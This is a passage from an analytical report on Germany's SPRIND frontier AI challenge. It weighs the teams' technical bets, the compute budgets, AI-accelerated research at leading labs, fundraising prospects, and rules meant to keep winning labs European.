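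In other ways the bets differ a lot. The entries in this table are rough judgements based on the papers and announcements:

| Team | How general the idea is | Computing needed | First sales | Result if it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Space Labs | Very, if it works for language | Low for small networks, high for large language models | Small, cheap models, possibly within two years | Possible rival to OpenAI |
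| Aionic Labs | Many industries, one kind of data | Low to moderate | Monitoring tools first, medical products later | Strong specialist |
| Ontic Labs | Any robot, in principle | High, if it learns from large amounts of video | Late, because robot makers have to adopt it first | Specialist supplier |
| UMA | Whatever its own robots can do | Moderate, plus the cost of the robots | Soon, if its warehouse robot works | Robot company |
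| Feyer | Any field with a good simulator | Moderate | Individual designs, possibly soon | Specialist in hardware design |

Weight Space Labs has the most direct route to competing with OpenAI, because a much cheaper way of building language models would help with everything people use them for. Continual learning would apply about as broadly, but SPRIND has not revealed which team is working on it.

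A specialised lab could still meet SPRIND's definition of a frontier lab, but it would do less for European independence. Even if Aionic Labs became the world leader in interpreting sensor data, a German ministry would need someone else's language model to summarise its files.

### What €3 million buys

Min thought €125 million alone was unlikely to give Europe an edge, and The Next Web called the sum modest by the standards of frontier labs.

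If a team spends half of its €3 million for Stage 1 on computing and rents chips at an assumed price of €2.50 per GPU-hour, it would get 600,000 GPU-hours. At €5, it would get half as many.

€1,500,000 ÷ €2.50 = 600,000 GPU-hours

600,000 GPU-hours ÷ 5,110 hours in seven months ≈ 117 GPUs

The other €1.5 million would pay for about 21 people if each cost €10,000 a month, which is fewer than UMA already employs.

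Mistral's data centre near Paris has room for almost 120 times as many chips, and Mistral is small next to the American labs. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its stock market launch in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is several hundred times the Challenge's entire budget.

If each chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 600,000 GPU-hours come to about 6.5 × 10²³ calculations. That would be enough to train Domyn's small language model, Domyn Edge, twice, but it is only about a fifth of what even the efficient version of EUROPA's planned model might need. No team could train a competitive large language model in Stage 1, and SPRIND doesn't ask for one.

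The same budget is generous for research. The Ontic Labs founders' 3DGSim model took about six days to train on one chip, so 600,000 hours would be enough for more than 4,000 such runs. Weight Space Labs' satellite-image experiment took 350 hours by Borth's figure, so the lab could repeat it about 1,700 times.

Costard responded to the criticism by saying that the €125 million is "only the first step". He told Min that the money should pay for developing the technology until its potential is visible, which should then unlock billions more. His argument holds only if researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of larger ones.

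A language model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much training text needs 100 times the computing. A winner that spent half of its €1 billion on chips at the same price would get 200 million GPU-hours, or 333 times the Stage 1 budget. If training text grew in proportion, its model could be only about 18 times as large as a Stage 1 model, because 18 × 18 is roughly 333. It would be about eight times as large as a model trained on a finalist's Stage 3 budget.

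An eightfold extrapolation seems manageable if a team has measured a steady trend across several sizes. So €125 million is probably enough to find out whether some of these ideas deserve more money. It is less certain that €1 billion would then be enough, since the company would be competing with labs that can raise dozens of times as much.

### Whether a lead would last

SPRIND hopes to get round this problem with a new S-curve. According to The Next Web's summary of the argument, early entry and expertise should matter more than capital on such a curve.

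Suppose a team finds a method that needs a tenth of the computing. With €1 billion, it could match what a rival achieves with €10 billion and the old method. That advantage would last only until the rival adopted the new method, because the rival's €10 billion would then again buy ten times as much as the team's €1 billion.

Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026), who work for the American venture capital firm NEA, doubt in *The Neolab Wild West* that a new architecture gives anyone a lasting lead. They write that developers of open models have replicated every architectural advance of the past three years, including mixtures of experts and better ways of handling long texts. They were arguing against the large labs, which hope that the next architecture will restore their lead, but copying is an even greater threat to a small lab with fewer chips.

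The evidence is somewhat one-sided, because an advance that nobody has copied may still be secret. SPRIND is relying on that possibility when it asks the teams for "technical secrets" in Stage 2.

According to Joshi and colleagues, an architecture is easier to copy than a specialised collection of training data, an environment in which a model can learn by trial and error, or a trustworthy way to check its answers. NEA invests in labs of this kind, so it has a financial interest in the theory, but the theory is useful for comparing SPRIND's teams.

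UMA could get all three from a fleet of working robots. Aionic Labs could get the first from hospitals or factories that share their measurements only with it. Feyer can check a design with simulators, but anyone can use the main ones. Weight Space Labs and Ontic Labs look the most exposed to competition, since rivals can download the same models and videos. The idea with the best chance of producing a rival to OpenAI is therefore also one of the easiest to copy.

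### Is 24 months too slow?

The large labs could also find the new method first. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on how fast one of them is progressing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to figures in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

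At 1.9 times the old pace, the field would make about 46 months of progress during the Challenge's 24 months. A team whose plan looked two years ahead of the field in July 2026 might be almost two years behind by July 2028, measured at the old pace.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs. At these rates, the 24 months would bring 26 to 70 months of progress, or about 34 at 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the result properly.

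Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He said that explaining the speed-up could give others a road map for going faster. If so, Anthropic already has the kind of technical secrets SPRIND wants, and the European teams will have to work without them.

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would be by November 2027, about a month after SPRIND plans to choose its three finalists. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment, and was giving her own opinion. A naive extrapolation is weak evidence for a date that early, but SPRIND's timetable does not allow for even a milder version of this scenario.

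The teams may be less far behind than these numbers indicate. METR's result concerns well-specified tasks, many with clear answers. A robot still needs time to pick up a physical box, and a new sensor has to collect data before anyone can learn from it. UMA and Aionic Labs are therefore less exposed than a team whose experiments run entirely on computers.

The teams can also use AI in their own research, but not the best models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable unreleased model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People often misjudge their own productivity, but these informal estimates suggest that using a public model would not close the gap.

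The leading labs may also slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. METR collected its evidence between mid-August and late October, too early to show whether his call had any effect. Planning around a slowdown would be risky for SPRIND.

SPRIND can do more about its own milestones. The published milestones do not fix a date for comparing teams with other systems, so the jury could measure each team against the best systems available on the day it decides. The date could change the result. If a team cut the cost of a task to a tenth of its July 2026 level by July 2028, while the leading labs cut their own costs to a third each year, the labs' costs would be only about 11 percent higher than the team's.

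The agreement for SPRIND's drone competition lets SPRIND change the detailed criteria and timing of the next stage, provided the changes apply to every team. A similar clause in the AI challenge would let it bring milestones forward in February 2027. The current schedule is probably too slow for language-model efficiency, where rivals move fastest.

### The search for €3 billion

Three rounds of €1 billion would total 24 times the Challenge's budget. One such round would be almost 38 times the €26.5 million that a single finalist can receive from SPRIND.

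SPRIND's past results are much more modest. In its December 2025 survey, project teams had attracted about €2.80 in private capital for each public euro. A finalist that matched this ratio would raise about €74 million.

That survey covered every kind of SPRIND project. For the earlier Challenges, SPRIND's *Press Releases* list the awards but not what the teams raised later. Nine teams began the first Challenge, on antiviral drugs, in 2021. Six later received €1.5 million each, and four reached a final phase worth up to €2.5 million each. In the Challenge on long-duration energy storage, six teams could receive up to €1 million each before SPRIND chose four finalists. These awards are all much smaller than the €15.5 million that an AI finalist can get in Stage 3, so these teams might be a poor guide even if their later funding were public.

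There is better evidence from other competitions that use the same legal instrument. ETIP Bioenergy's *Legal Aspects of PCP Calls* (2026) presents results from EU-funded pre-commercial procurements involving 349 companies and 63 universities. The share of contractors that had already brought at least part of their solution to market rose with each phase:

| Last phase reached | Had commercialised |
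|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 86% |

The organisers picked the most promising contractors to continue, so the increase does not prove that the later phases caused the success. But the results support SPRIND's choice of format, at least for getting research into products. About half the contractors had increased their revenue thanks to the work.

The investment figures are less encouraging for SPRIND. Only 24.2 percent of the start-ups had secured equity investment since the competition, and ETIP Bioenergy does not give the amounts. Of all contractors, 17 percent had no plans to commercialise anything. Many of these companies were solving a specific problem for a public buyer, which is a good way to get a first customer but rarely leads to a €1 billion company.

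In 2026, however, the European companies AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence each raised more than $1 billion very early, which shows that investors will put such sums into unproven European AI. But those investors were backing Yann LeCun and David Silver, two of the best-known researchers in the field. SPRIND's teams include respected professors and the people behind a popular robotics library, but nobody with a comparable record of raising money.

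Joshi and colleagues put the usual range for research-first AI companies at $50 million to $500 million before they have any revenue. They also estimate that general-purpose frontier labs account for 93.6 percent of the $1.68 trillion combined valuation of private AI labs, which leaves about $108 billion for all specialist labs worldwide. If each of SPRIND's three winners sold new investors a fifth of the company for €1 billion, the three would be worth €15 billion together, and they would have to reach that noticeable share of the specialist market within two years.

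SPRIND's network of 24 investors could not fill the gap alone. Members must be able to join rounds of at least €50 million. Even if each put in €50 million, a lot for funds that may manage only €100 million, the total of €1.2 billion would cover one round. The European Investment Fund could help, as it is raising €15 billion to unlock up to €80 billion for growing companies, according to The Next Web. Otterbach told SPRIND that frontier AI is too large for any one nation to support.

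The goal of three winners also conflicts somewhat with backing long shots. SPRIND's *Who's behind this?* describes the agency as "explicitly mandated to try things that can fail". If each of the ten teams had an independent 5 percent chance of becoming a lab worth €1 billion of new investment, there would be a 40 percent chance of at least one success but only about a 1 percent chance of three or more. For three or more to be likelier than not, each team would need a chance of roughly 26 percent, and the jury would have to keep every future winner in the competition.

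One large round by 2028 therefore seems possible, especially for a robotics company with paying customers, but three seem very unlikely. A single success could still justify the public money, even though it would look like a failure against SPRIND's own target.

### Keeping the winners in Europe

SPRIND takes no equity in exchange for its money, so it has no shareholder vote when a founder wants to sell. Otterbach sees this as an advantage for the founders. In the July press release he called the €125 million "a launchpad, not the endgame" and said it would leave the teams in control. He also wants European majorities among the shareholders of Europe's AI companies, presumably because shareholders decide whether a company moves or is sold.

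The first part of his argument is sound. With SPRIND's funding, founders don't have to sell shares to raise the same €26.5 million. If they did, at a company value of €100 million after the investment, they would give up 26.5 percent.

The €1 billion round would affect ownership far more. If the company were valued at €5 billion after the round, the new investors would own 20 percent of it, but at €2 billion they would own half. The published rules don't require the money to come from Europe, so a majority could pass to non-European investors in one or two rounds. SPRIND could buy shares itself, but a 5 percent stake at the €5 billion valuation would cost €250 million, well over half of what it invested in 2025.

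The drone agreement gives SPRIND a veto over deals with companies from outside the EU. SPRIND's April 2026 guidance for all its competitions refers to the same section of the agreement on restructurings, so the AI teams probably have a similar clause. Under the drone agreement, a transfer or exclusive licence without approval is void. The rights a team grants SPRIND normally last five years after the agreement ends, which would be about July 2033 for a finalist.

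Three recent cases show how much such a clause could do. AMD, an American chip company, bought the Finnish lab Silo AI, a deal The Next Web cites as an example of European AI talent and technology ending up under foreign ownership. The clause would have let SPRIND refuse approval or demand the intellectual property. But it could not have stopped AMD from hiring the researchers, and most of a young lab's value is in what its researchers know.

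Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, is a harder case. In April 2026, The Next Web described an "emerging partnership" between Aleph Alpha and Cohere and counted it among exits to American buyers, although Cohere is Canadian. A partnership can shift a company's research and customers abroad long before a sale. The clause would apply to a merger or an exclusive licence between the two companies, but apparently not to a non-exclusive licence or a shared product.

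The third buyer was the German software company SAP. In May 2026, it acquired Prior Labs, which builds foundation models for tables of data, and committed more than €1 billion, according to Joshi and colleagues. They write that SAP wanted the specialist team because general language models do not handle such data well enough. The restrictions on foreign buyers would not apply to a deal like this because the buyer is European. For a plain transfer of results, the drone agreement requires only 45 days' notice, and SPRIND can object if the transfer would harm its own access to the results.

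Whether this would count as success is debatable, because the technology stays in Europe and a large company uses it, but Europe has one fewer independent lab. Aionic Labs, which also works with numbers that language models handle badly, could easily attract a similar offer. SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, sits on the Challenge's jury, so one of the judges works for a company that might want to buy one of the teams.

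Acquisitions are common enough to plan for. In the EU competitions described by ETIP Bioenergy, 12.1 percent of the start-ups had merged or been acquired, four times the share that had gone public.

SPRIND wants each winner to raise €1 billion and remain European, but stronger protection would also make the money harder to raise. Investors pay more for a company if they expect to be able to sell it later, and some of the richest potential buyers are American. A fund that thinks SPRIND might block a sale to AMD or Google will offer less or invest elsewhere.
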